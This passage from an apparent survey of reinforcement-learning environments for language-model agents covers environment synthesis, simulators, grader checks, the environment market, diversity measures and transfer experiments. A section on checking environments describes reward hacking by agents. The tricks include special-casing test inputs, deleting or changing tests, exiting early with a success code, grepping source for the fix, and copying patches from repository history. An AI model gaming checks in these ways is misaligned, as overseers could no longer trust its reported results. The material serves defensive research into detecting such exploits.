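During training, another model plays the user. At each turn, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its calls include all the expected ones with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise. Unlike a single final score, these per-turn rewards show which turn went wrong. However, they penalize an agent that reaches the same result through different calls, even though a check of the final database would accept that result.

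Researchers at Apple built SynthAPI, a pipeline that can vary the tools, the stored data and the tasks independently, which lets them study the effect of each. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), they concede that content a model invents from scratch lacks semantic depth. The pipeline in *Terrarium* keeps its applications closer to real ones by condensing web search results and recordings of an agent using a real app into a specification, then building a working imitation from it.

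Environments that a model operates through a screen are especially resource-intensive, because each rollout normally occupies a live page, an emulator or a virtual machine. *MintAct* (2026) describes coding agents that write lightweight substitutes, thousands of which can run directly on the training cluster. A language model judges whether the agent being trained completed the task. The same model scores the held-out tasks, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors could score well in both training and testing.

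### Simulating the environment's responses

A language model can also take the place of the software. Given a description $d$ of the environment, the history $h_t$ and the agent's latest action $a_t$, it predicts what the agent would see next:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t)$$

Such a model is a *language world model*. It needs no installation and can imitate systems that nobody could safely or legally copy. But no real files or databases exist behind its answers, so if the agent deletes a file on turn 3, the simulator must still treat the file as deleted on turn 30. *EnvFactory* (2026) warns that simulators often hallucinate, which makes it hard for agents to transfer what they learn to real applications. Each step may also require another call to a large model.

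*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two simulators trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains, including terminals, web search, Android phones and desktop computers. The team expanded a small pool of recorded office-style workflows into 4,000 simulated environments by varying the starting conditions and the requests. Because there is no database to check, a written rubric describes how each task should end.

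Instructions to the simulator can create conditions that are rare in real systems. One instruction specifies a machine with 2 gigabytes of free disk space, where a software download finishes but the installation fails. Another describes a fictional 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars, and the simulator generates news and records consistent with that premise. An agent cannot answer questions about this world from memory, so it has to learn to search.

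Without such grounding, training in simulation lowered an agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of tasks across 32 applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%. Training with detailed instructions raised it to 36.1%. The Qwen team calls the initial state the bottleneck, since the simulator needs information about what the imaginary system contains. The simulator's fidelity is also limited. A judge compared predictions with real responses on a scale of 0 to 100, and the larger simulator averaged 58.7, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, but only 37.8 on web search.

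| Method | Example | Size | Usual grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect benchmarks | AgentGym-RL | 5 scenarios | Each benchmark's own |
| Convert coding problems | CodeGym | About 13,000 environments | Comparison with a known answer |
| Mine repositories | SWE-Universe | 807,693 environments | Script that runs the code |
| Generate software | Agent World Model | 1,000 environments | Database comparison and a language model |
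| Simulate responses | Qwen-AgentWorld | 4,000 environments | Written rubric |

### Checking an environment before use

Impossible tasks waste training, so builders check that each task can be solved. Repository tasks already have a known solution, the maintainers' fix. For CodeGym, a language model writes ten candidate programs that call the tools, and the environment counts as solvable if at least one passes every test. ToolVerse replays its golden trace and then gives another model up to eight attempts at the task. This second check removes broken tasks, but also valid ones too hard for the checking model.

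Buyers of environments apply similar rules. Some of the 18 people whom Epoch AI interviewed wanted a model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. If the model never passes, a person who has not seen the answer can try the task to show that it is feasible.

The reference solution also tests the grader, which should reject the starting state and accept the solved one. This condition can fail, and an audit in *Train What You Deploy* marked 6.9% of one task set invalid. A grader that meets the condition can still reject good work. Badertdinov and colleagues found tests that require a function name the issue never mentions, so they supply the names and signatures that the tests use, which users can add to the task.

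Language models are not a reliable substitute for human reviewers at this stage. With the prompt that Badertdinov and colleagues chose for judging issues, 83% of the issues flagged as unclear were flagged correctly. But a single judge using that prompt caught only 10% of the issues that human annotators had found unclear. Three judges should catch more, but probably not most of them.

Builders also need to look for ways to pass without doing the task, starting with the grader. An agent that builds environments can take shortcuts too. For the calendar bug, it could write a script that searches the source code for the maintainers' new line. This script would fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one without ever running the parser. In *SWE-Universe*, a language model checks each script for this trick while the builder is still working, and rejects any script that uses it. When Claude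 Opus 4.5 was the builder on a benchmark of 320 pull requests, 85.0% of its scripts distinguished the two versions, but only 77.8% did so without such a shortcut.

The policy can also cheat when the test suite is sound. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists deleting or changing tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting early with a code that signals success. Running hidden tests in a fresh sandbox blocks most tampering, but a model can still copy the fix if the builder leaves later commits in the repository's history. *One to More, More to One* (2026) reviewed a pilot in which agents worked without restrictions. The agents searched the full history, downloaded newer versions and looked for the fix on public hosting sites. The researchers then removed all future history from the sandboxes, keeping only older version tags that some projects need to build.

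Tests alone cannot show whether a model copied a correct patch, so the monitoring system in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) records the commands, network requests and files behind each patch. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a language model examines every passing submission during training and cancels the reward if it finds a successful hack. Judges also review tasks that no rollout solved to check whether the tasks are hard or broken.

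All of these checks concern whether the reward matches the task, so they can reduce reward hacking but do not look for proxy goals.

### Shared standards and the market

Most environments for language models have one command that resets the environment and another that performs a step, a pattern from OpenAI Gym, a 2016 reinforcement learning toolkit. CodeGym uses this pattern directly, and OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face launched in October 2025, applies it to environments packaged in containers. NeMo Gym is NVIDIA's open library for building environments and connecting them to training software, and NVIDIA uses it for its Nemotron models. For their tools, ToolVerse and Agent World Model use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside software.

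Prime Intellect, the company that trained INTELLECT-3, runs the Environments Hub, where developers share environments. Dataconomy reports that the company sells the computing power to run them and calls the hub a "Hugging Face for RL environments", a reference to the site for sharing models. According to Epoch AI, the environments there use Prime Intellect's own lightweight library instead of Docker containers. Shared formats make it easier to combine many environments, but they can also make the interfaces more alike.

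The largest AI developers both build and buy environments. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI's interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each and contracts at six or seven figures per quarter. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights make an environment four to five times as expensive.

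These prices are much higher than the cost of having a model write the software, which can be under a dollar, but training on a bad environment can cost more than buying it. The startup Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task in training. One researcher told Epoch AI that many website copies are buggy and useless because people have a model write them with little care. Epoch AI's interviewees mentioned protection against reward hacking more consistently than any other quality.

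Investors have continued to fund companies that specialize in reinforcement learning environments. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) and *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) report two of the rounds. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) profiles a company that simulates financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, says four of the top five closed-source American laboratories are customers, and estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful. Larger data suppliers are also entering the market. Scale AI wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved such environments, and Mercor agreed in July to buy Deeptune, which simulates workplaces.

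This market also affects which kinds of environments models train in. A founder told Epoch AI that laboratories concentrate on work that is valuable and quantifiable, which favors coding and office tasks. Fewer suppliers build environments for work that has less commercial value or no clear way to score it.

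## How can the diversity of environments be measured?

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of environments in the mix, but this ignores how much training each one receives. Entropy provides a correction. If environment $i$ receives a share $p_i$ of the training, the effective number of environments is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

A hundred environments with equal shares of training have an effective number of 100. If one environment instead takes half the training and the other 99 share the rest equally, the entropy is about 2.99 and the effective number is about 20. The result also depends on whether the developer counts shares in tasks or in tokens, since one coding rollout can be far longer than the answer to a puzzle.

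The effective number still treats every environment as completely different from every other, so 20 mazes with different layouts count as 20. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, a system in which one language model both writes environments and learns to solve them, use a measure that accounts for similarity. They convert the text of each environment into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute how similar each pair is. If $K$ is the table of similarities among $n$ environments and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the *Vendi score* is

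$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Two unrelated environments score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.2. In one SPADE run, the model wrote 866 environments without any source documents. A sample of 100 of them scored about 4, compared with 68 for the full system. At one stage the model wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row with different layouts.

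A diversity score based on text can still be high when environments require the same actions. Environments that simulate a bank and a flower shop have very different descriptions, but both might only require the model to look up a record and change it.

### What counts as a new environment?

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three things that developers might increase. More *trajectories* means more recorded attempts at the same tasks. More *tasks* means new goals, constraints or starting conditions under the same rules. More *environments*, in their strict sense, means different rules of interaction. For the calendar library, a new trajectory could be another attempt at the leap-year bug, a new task could be a different bug with the same tools, and a new environment could have a graphical editor in place of the shell.

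They also define a distance between two environments $E$ and $E'$:

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

Here a policy $\pi$ acts in both environments for $H$ steps, and $z$ is the record of its observations, actions and feedback. $D$ measures how much the two distributions of records differ, and the distance is the largest difference that any policy in the set $\Pi$ can produce. If the distance is zero, the environments are equivalent for the policies in $\Pi$, even if their code has nothing in common. In practice, a developer could only compare the records of a few agents, so the measured distance would depend on which agents it chose.

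### Text, code and skills

Most builders use simpler measures. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), some filter out environments with similar text, while others count the tool categories or types of web task they cover. Wang and colleagues compared the code of their 1,000 generated applications and found no structural duplicates among functions in different applications and little overlap in class names. But all the applications use the same tool protocol and grading method, a similarity that comparing application code does not reveal.

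Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, tried to measure the skills that environments require. Their pool contained 200 puzzles and games that present images. For each one, they collected 40 attempts by two models and had GPT-5 break these down into skills such as "identifying the target position", which gave 72 core skills overall. An algorithm then built a training set $S$ by repeatedly adding the environment $e$ with the highest gain:

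$$\text{Gain}(e \mid S) = \text{NewCoverage} - \text{Redundancy} - \text{Conflict}$$

*Redundancy* is the similarity between the skill profile of $e$ and the closest profile already in the set. *Conflict* is high if training on $e$ would push the model's parameters in the opposite direction from training on an environment in the set. The algorithm stopped once it had covered every core skill, which took 30 environments.

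The researchers compared this skill-based selection with two other sets of 30 environments, chosen for dissimilar descriptions or dissimilar code. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on each set and tested it on 30 held-out environments. The average gain relative to the untrained model's scores was 2.8% with the description-based set, 19.5% with the code-based set and 40.3% with the skill-based set. The starting scores were low. For example, training on the skill-based set raised success on single-turn tasks from 13.8% to 21.0%.

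However, skill coverage may not explain this result. When the researchers removed the conflict term, the algorithm still had to cover every core skill, but the gain fell from 40.3% to 2.8%. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing environments that don't interfere with each other in training, which is different from choosing diverse ones.

Another option is to treat two environments as similar if training in one improves performance in the other. Zhu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on text versions of six puzzles, including rotating a grid and reading a grid in a spiral. Training only on the spiral puzzle raised one model's accuracy on rotation from 72.5% to 92.8%, slightly higher than training on rotation itself (92.0%), so by this measure the two puzzles were nearly the same environment for that model.

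Xi and colleagues found transfer between WebShop, a simulated online store, and SearchQA, a question-answering environment, and attributed it to both being about searching. An interface can limit transfer. Agents trained in BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step, came to depend on the list. Environments can also differ in how a model best learns them. *AutoEnv* (2025) reports success rates from 52% to 88% in one generated environment, depending on the learning method, and 0% in another with every method. Measuring overlap through transfer takes a lot of compute, because each environment needs a separate training run.

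### Which properties of an environment predict transfer?

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that predict how well a model performs outside its training environment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid; ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text; and SciWorld, which is similar to ALFWorld but harder and set in a laboratory.

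The team measured two properties across 128 attempts in each environment. *State information richness* is the average number of characters in the state descriptions the model receives. *Planning complexity* is the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as the maximum of 50 steps. To measure transfer, the team ranked the training environments by the model's success in each test environment, then added up each training environment's ranks.

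| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

SciWorld and Sokoban, which did best, both have fairly long descriptions and attempts, while WebShop has short attempts and ALFWorld has short descriptions. Realism did not explain the ranking. The model succeeded on 13.0% of SciWorld tasks after training on Sokoban and 10.0% after training on ALFWorld, which is more realistic.

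But the model had succeeded on 18.0% of SciWorld tasks before either kind of training, so both lowered its success, Sokoban by less than ALFWorld. Training on WebShop lowered it slightly less than Sokoban did, to 13.8%. All 12 scores behind the table's rankings were below their starting values. Sokoban's advantage over ALFWorld on SciWorld also disappeared when the team doubled the Sokoban training to 300 steps, which left success at 9.7%.

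Four environments are too few to establish a correlation. The rank correlation with transfer is 0.4 for richness and 0.6 for planning complexity, where 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 24 ways to rank four environments, nine would give a correlation of at least 0.4, five would give at least 0.6, and one would give perfect agreement, so a random ranking could easily match these results. Liu and colleagues also chose the two properties after seeing the rankings, and they call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Their follow-up experiment, which added irrelevant text to the model's observations, tests richness more directly.

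Planning complexity is also hard to separate from difficulty. Each failure counts as 50 steps, so an environment where the model usually fails looks complex. The four environments rank in the same order by planning complexity as by the model's initial failure rate, and a stronger model would make them look simpler.

Transfer also depended on whether the team first gave the model a supervised warm-up on example attempts from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. With the warm-up, training on Sokoban lowered success on WebShop from 38.3% to 34.0%. Without it, success fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. The warm-up had the opposite effect on Sokoban, which it did not include. Training on WebShop lowered success on Sokoban from 14.1% to 9.0% with the warm-up, but barely changed it without. The examples seem to have protected the skills they covered and made others easier to lose, although Sokoban was the only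 environment left out.

Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made an even larger difference. After the warm-up and training on ALFWorld, the model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it reasoned before acting and 1.0% if it did not. Both versions had improved greatly on ALFWorld. Most other scores outside the training environment were also lower without reasoning, but some Sokoban scores were higher. A ranking of environments by transfer may therefore hold only for one way of preparing and running the model.

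### Levels of held-out testing

How much a test reveals about generalization depends on what the training and test tasks still have in common.

| What is new in the test | Example after training on calendar bugs | What may stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Another bug in the same library | Code, tools, style of tests |
| Task | Adding a feature to the library | Code and tools |
| Environment | A database application with its own tools | Prompt template, answer format, type of grader |
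| Domain | Financial filings | Harness and type of grader |
| Harness | The same bugs through a graphical editor | The tasks themselves |

Held-out environments may still resemble the training environments if both come from the same source, because they can share wording, formats and the habits of the people who wrote them. Zeng and colleagues took their 50 held-out environments from the same suite of 400 as their training environments, and Zhu and colleagues drew their 30 at random from the same pool of 200.

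Closely related environments are a more serious problem. The 30 training environments that Zhu and colleagues' algorithm selected include DoorKey, LavaGap and MultiRoom, which all involve finding a way through rooms in a first-person view. A random split of such a pool could easily put one of these in training and another in the test, which could inflate the test result. In the grid puzzles, training on rotation alone raised accuracy on the spiral puzzle from 76.2% to 93.0%. If rotation were in training and spiral in the test, this gain would look like strong generalization to a held-out environment.

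Changing the harness tests something different from changing the tasks, and it can lower scores more. *Orchard* (2026) describes a software agent that solved 64.3% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with its best harness. It scored 51.0% on a multilingual version with the same harness, but as low as 45.0% on the original tasks with other harnesses. Most benchmarks for tool use don't measure this weakness because, as *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) notes, they test a model only through the interface released with them, even though just renaming the tools can lower accuracy.

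This may be partly because models learn patterns in the interface instead of what the tools do. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), which studies supervised training on recorded attempts, finds that these shortcuts are more likely when an environment has many tools and little data. Adding tools without adding data could therefore raise a count-based measure of diversity while encouraging shortcuts.

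*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between two harnesses by counting the components that differ. It divides a harness into five components: the system prompt, tool interface, observations, context management and workflow. Each component has three versions, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations. The training set of 18 harnesses includes every pair of versions from different components equally often. The paper tests on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code, which is outside this collection.

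The two tests can give very different results. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained in a single harness, its score on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office-style tasks, rose from 18.1% to 37.3% on the held-out combinations but only from 33.9% to 39.0% in Claude Code. On a harder set of professional tasks, its score rose from 7.2% to 10.2% on the held-out combinations and fell from 6.8% to 5.8% in Claude Code. Success on unseen variants of the researchers' own harness is therefore weak evidence that a model can work in a harness built by others.

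A harness is also no longer held out once a model has trained in it. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained in one harness gained 3.3 and 4.6 points in two unseen ones. A model trained in all three gained 9.5 and 20.3 points in the same two, but these larger gains measure performance in harnesses it had trained in.

### Measuring variety in graders and exploits

To test the claim that variety prevents narrow exploits, a developer needs to know how much of the mix rewards the same exploit. None of the measures above provides this. The taxonomy by Luo and colleagues describes rewards by how often they arrive, how finely they are graded and where they come from. But it treats the reward as part of the task, so it does not count an environment with a new grader as a new environment. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how reliable the feedback signal is and how much it varies across environments,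 but do not propose an index of exploits.

Other statistics about graders also don't show whether the same trick would fool them all. In *SPADE*, Liu and colleagues found that the average number of distinct reward levels per environment rose from 3.7 to 5.8 during training. The scoring became finer, but one trick could still have worked in every environment. Wang and colleagues had their language model judges grade the same rollouts repeatedly to check their consistency. Pairs of verdicts from GPT-5.1 agreed 91.2% of the time, but a consistent judge can still accept the same bad work every time.

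The behavioral distance could detect a difference between two graders, but only if the set of policies includes one that they score differently. Suppose one test suite for the calendar parser checks only the year 2024, and another also checks 2028. A genuine fix passes both, so the distance would be zero if every policy wrote one. The difference appears only if the set includes a policy that writes a special case for 2024, which passes the first suite and fails the second.

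A more direct measure would start with a list of known exploits. For each exploit $x$, the developer would calculate the share of training in which it pays:

$$q_x = \sum_i p_i \, s_i(x)$$

where $s_i(x)$ is 1 if the exploit earns a reward in environment $i$ and 0 otherwise. As an illustration, if special-casing the test inputs works in 90 of 100 environments with equal shares, then $q_x = 0.9$, even though the effective number of environments is 100. This measure cannot cover exploits that nobody has thought of.

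*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) provides the closest evidence on proxy goals. It studies agents trained by reinforcement learning on data where a superficial cue in the prompt predicted which tool to use. The agents learned to follow the cue instead of considering what the task needed. The effect was stronger when the cue and the task were more closely correlated, and it largely disappeared when the correlation was below about 80%. This suggests that the number of environments matters less than how often the proxy and the intended goal lead to the same action across those environments. The 80% figure comes from small, controlled datasets, and agents seemed to become more prone to relying on the cue as they got better at using a tool, so the threshold may be different for more capable models.

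## Does variety improve performance in environments the model has not seen?

A model that trains in more environments usually also trains on more tasks, so a higher score afterward doesn't show that variety caused the improvement. The most informative experiments fix the total amount of training and change only the number of environments, so each added environment leaves less training for the others. In most of these experiments, variety still improves performance in unseen environments, although the models are small and the benefit depends heavily on which environments the researchers chose.

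### From one puzzle environment to 256

Zeng and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of this kind on their puzzle suite, RLVE-Gym. They set aside 50 of its 400 environments for testing and built four training collections from the rest, each containing all the smaller ones. The smallest contained only multiplication. The second had four environments, including division and sorting. The third had 16, including shortest paths and Hamiltonian paths, and the last had 256.

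The team trained four models separately on each collection. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and the others were reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, two of which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Every run used the same settings, with 128 problems per training step and 16 attempts at each problem. All the problems in a step were multiplications when the team used the smallest collection, while each environment in the largest supplied about one problem every two steps.

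The test used 2,500 problems, 50 from each held-out environment, at the five easiest difficulty levels. All four models were more accurate when trained on larger collections of environments. The amount of data can't explain this, because the multiplication generator can produce unlimited new problems.

The choice of environments might explain part of this result. The team tested only one sequence of collections, which started with multiplication and then added mostly arithmetic. Training on a different single environment, such as one about logical constraints, might have prepared the models better for the test. Larger collections are also more likely to include an environment that closely resembles a test environment. For example, the test set includes environments named MinimumSpanningTree and CountdownClose, and the 256 training environments include MinimumSpanningTreeCounting and CountdownEqual.

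Outside benchmarks avoid this problem. Zeng and colleagues took ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. They trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours, and its average score on six benchmarks of math, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead for 3,600 GPU hours raised the average score by only 0.49 points.

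This result shows that a small model that has stopped improving on its old data can improve again when trained on new environments. It is unclear whether the model needed as many as 400, because the comparison run reused the old dataset and the new run also adjusted problem difficulty as the model improved.

Another comparison started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning. The team trained it for the same number of steps on either the varied puzzles in RLVE-Gym or DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 math problems. The RLVE-Gym version scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on coding, logic and most of the math benchmarks, and about equally well on AIME, a high-school math competition. Some of the gain may again have come from adaptive difficulty rather than variety.

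### Twenty thousand coding problems, divided or not

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, asked whether a fixed number of problems is more useful in one environment or in several. They used four environments built around short programs:

- In *induction*, the model sees a description and some example inputs and outputs, and writes the function that produces them.
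- In *deduction*, it sees a function and an input, and predicts the output.
- In *abduction*, it sees a function and an output, and finds an input that produces it.
- In *fuzzing*, it looks for a valid input that makes a test of the function fail.

For example, if the function doubles a number and adds one, a deduction problem might be to find the output when the input is 3, and an abduction problem might be to find an input that gives 7.

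The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on either 20,000 induction problems or 5,000 problems from each environment. The mixed version did clearly better on two math benchmarks, although neither version had trained on math. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mixed version was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. It achieved this despite training on only a quarter as many problems from induction, the environment most like LiveCodeBench.

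More data of the same kind didn't have this effect. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real programming-contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance leveled off early. But their test of variety, like the one on RLVE-Gym, used only one single-environment baseline. Deduction requires the model to work through a calculation by hand, so training on 20,000 deduction problems alone might have improved its math as much as the mix did.

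The earlier results from the puzzle suites are more mixed. In ReSyn, performance was best with 400 environments but worse with 100 than with 25. In TRON, diagrams alone produced most of the average gain.

### Transfer among five agent environments

Puzzles and coding problems mostly require a single answer, but Xi and colleagues studied agents that act over many turns. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested them in all five: the online store WebShop, the question-answering environment SearchQA, the crafting game TextCraft, the simulated household ALFWorld and the grid world BabyAI. The table shows the 7B model's scores out of 100, in bold where the training and test environments match.

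| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training raised the 7B model's score by an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained an average of 50.7 and 3.3 points. Of the 7B model's 20 scores in unseen environments, 15 rose, as did 13 of the 3B model's.

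The effect varies widely between pairs of training and test environments. SearchQA training raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, and BabyAI training lowered it by 18.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on BabyAI's list of available actions. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so reliance on the list can't be the whole explanation. The March version of the paper calls transfer to unseen environments "weaker" than transfer within one environment. The ICML 2026 abstract, titled *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable", which fits these numbers better.

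### Does a second environment help?

Xi and colleagues then took each 7B model that had trained in one environment and trained it in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Scores in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average. The WebShop model's score on WebShop fell by just 0.2 points after training in TextCraft, but the TextCraft model's score on TextCraft fell by 9.3 points after training in SearchQA.

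In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model scored lower in the second environment than a model trained only there, and across all pairs it averaged 2.3 points lower. These results are somewhat less favorable than the paper's description of the scores as matching or exceeding those of the model trained only in the second environment.

In the same results, adding a second training environment did little to improve the 7B model's performance in unseen environments. The model gained an average of 3.4 points in unseen environments after training in one environment and 3.8 points after training in two, even though the second environment came with extra training. After two environments, a third of the unseen scores were below those of the untrained model, compared with a quarter after one.

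The order of training often mattered more than the additional environment. Training in BabyAI before SearchQA produced a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than training in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good starting point for the stricter SearchQA.

They also compared training in all five environments one after another with training on a random mixture of them. The final scores were similar, and they concluded that mixed training improves the overall balance. This result is useful for a developer who wants one model to handle several known environments, but it isn't evidence about unseen ones, because the model had trained in every environment in the test.

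Two environments may be too few. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) increased the number of generated tool-use environments in steps from 0 to 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978. The average score on four sets of benchmark tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, growing fastest before 500 environments.

Part of that gain comes from training at all, rather than from variety, because the score for zero environments is that of the untrained Qwen3-8B. About half of the average gain comes from one set of web-search tasks, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. Dong and colleagues also don't say whether they kept the number of tasks or training steps fixed, so the models that saw more environments may have trained on more data.

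*EnvFactory* also reports diminishing returns for tool use, based on a larger improvement from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second improvement would probably be smaller even if every environment were equally useful.

### Keeping the tasks and changing the harness

*Harness Scaling*, by Bai and colleagues, varied the harness, which is the software around the model, rather than the tasks. It compared training in a single harness, which had transferred poorly to Claude Code, with training in 18 harnesses. Both used the same office-style tasks and 300 training steps.

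With GRPO, increasing the number of training harnesses from one to 18 raised the 4B model's average over three benchmarks and both kinds of unseen harness from 29.8% to 39.0%, and a 30B model's average from 37.3% to 42.8%. In Claude Code, the gain was especially clear on the professional tasks, where the 4B model's score rose from 5.8% to 14.8%.

On the office-style benchmark, the 30B model trained in a single harness scored 59.8% in that harness and 48.1% in unseen combinations of harness components. The version trained with more variety scored 59.6% and 58.6%, respectively.

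Training in all 243 harnesses gave worse results than training in the selected 18, even though the larger set included the harnesses used in the test. The fixed training budget may explain this. Running 16 tasks in each of 300 steps gives 4,800 task slots, which is about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses but only about 20 with 243.

Choosing a balanced set of harnesses also helped. The 4B model scored 52.8% in unseen combinations with the balanced set, 47.9% with 18 random harnesses, and 37.3% with a single harness, so random variety provided most of the gain.

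The main method presented every task in two similar harnesses, so the researchers also checked whether the models gained only from seeing each task twice. Repeating a task in the same harness had mixed effects, while using two different harnesses consistently gave better results. This is good evidence that the change of harness itself helped.

### When domains interfere with each other

Adding a domain can also make a model worse at the others. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 7,500 examples each of math, code, instruction following and open-ended chat. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after ordinary GRPO training.

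| Domain | 8B before | 8B after | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 13.2 | 29.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 |
| Code | 17.5 | 21.2 | 33.1 | 26.0 |
| Instruction following | 14.3 | 27.3 | 21.0 | 20.7 |
| Chat | 44.7 | 62.8 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Average | 22.4 | 35.1 | 42.8 | 43.0 |

The 8B model improved in every domain. The 30B model improved in math and chat but lost 7 points in code, so its average barely changed. The 30B model started from much higher scores, especially in math, which may have left it less room to improve from the mix and more room to get worse.

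Lin and colleagues also trained a 4B model on each of the four domains separately and on all four together. Joint training gave clearly lower scores in math, chat and instruction following, and slightly lower scores in code. Part of this gap may be due to less training in each domain rather than interference between domains. If the batches were the same size, the joint run had only a quarter as much training in each domain at any given step.

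The paper attributes some of the damage to consecutive updates that partly undo each other. For example, a math update might make a word less likely in some context, and the next chat update might make it more likely again. To test this, the researchers applied one math update and then one chat update to a 4B model in 32 trials. The amount of reversal correlated with the damage to math at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69). Reversals seem to matter, but the evidence for how much is weak.

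Their remedy gives one domain extra weight at each step and discourages updates that reverse the previous one. With the same mix, it raised the 30B model's code score to 45.3 and its average to 48.2. The loss in code was therefore not an inevitable result of training on several domains. For the 8B model, the method's average was only 0.35 points above that of GRPO with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

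Interference between domains varies in strength. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares mixed training with training separate models and merging them, using math, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. It reports little interference and finds that domains that depend on reasoning help each other. Interference may also be temporary. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trains a 4B model on code, math, question answering and creative writing in turn, and examines how skills recover after a later stage damages them.

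These studies mostly test models on new problems from domains included in training. They show that variety can lower performance in familiar domains, which a developer has to weigh against any gain in unfamiliar ones.

### Which comparisons hold training constant?

The experiments fix different quantities, which affects how much each can show about variety.

| Comparison | Held constant | Largest model | Result in unseen settings |
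|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues: 1 to 256 puzzle environments | Training settings | 7B | Better with larger collections |
| He and colleagues: 25 to 400 puzzle environments | About 16,000 problems | 7B | Best with 400, worst with 100 |
| Sancaktar and colleagues: 1 or 4 coding environments | 20,000 problems | 8B | Better at math with 4 |
| Bai and colleagues: 1 or 18 harnesses | Tasks and training steps | 30B | Better with 18 |
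| Xi and colleagues: 1 or 2 agent environments | Nothing, since the second adds training | 7B | About 0.3 points better with 2 |
| Dong and colleagues: 0 to 1,978 tool environments | No stated budget | 8B | Better, with slower gains after 500 |

The first four comparisons are the strongest evidence that variety itself helps. But even when they match the number of problems or steps, the amount of compute may differ, because some environments lead to much longer rollouts than others.

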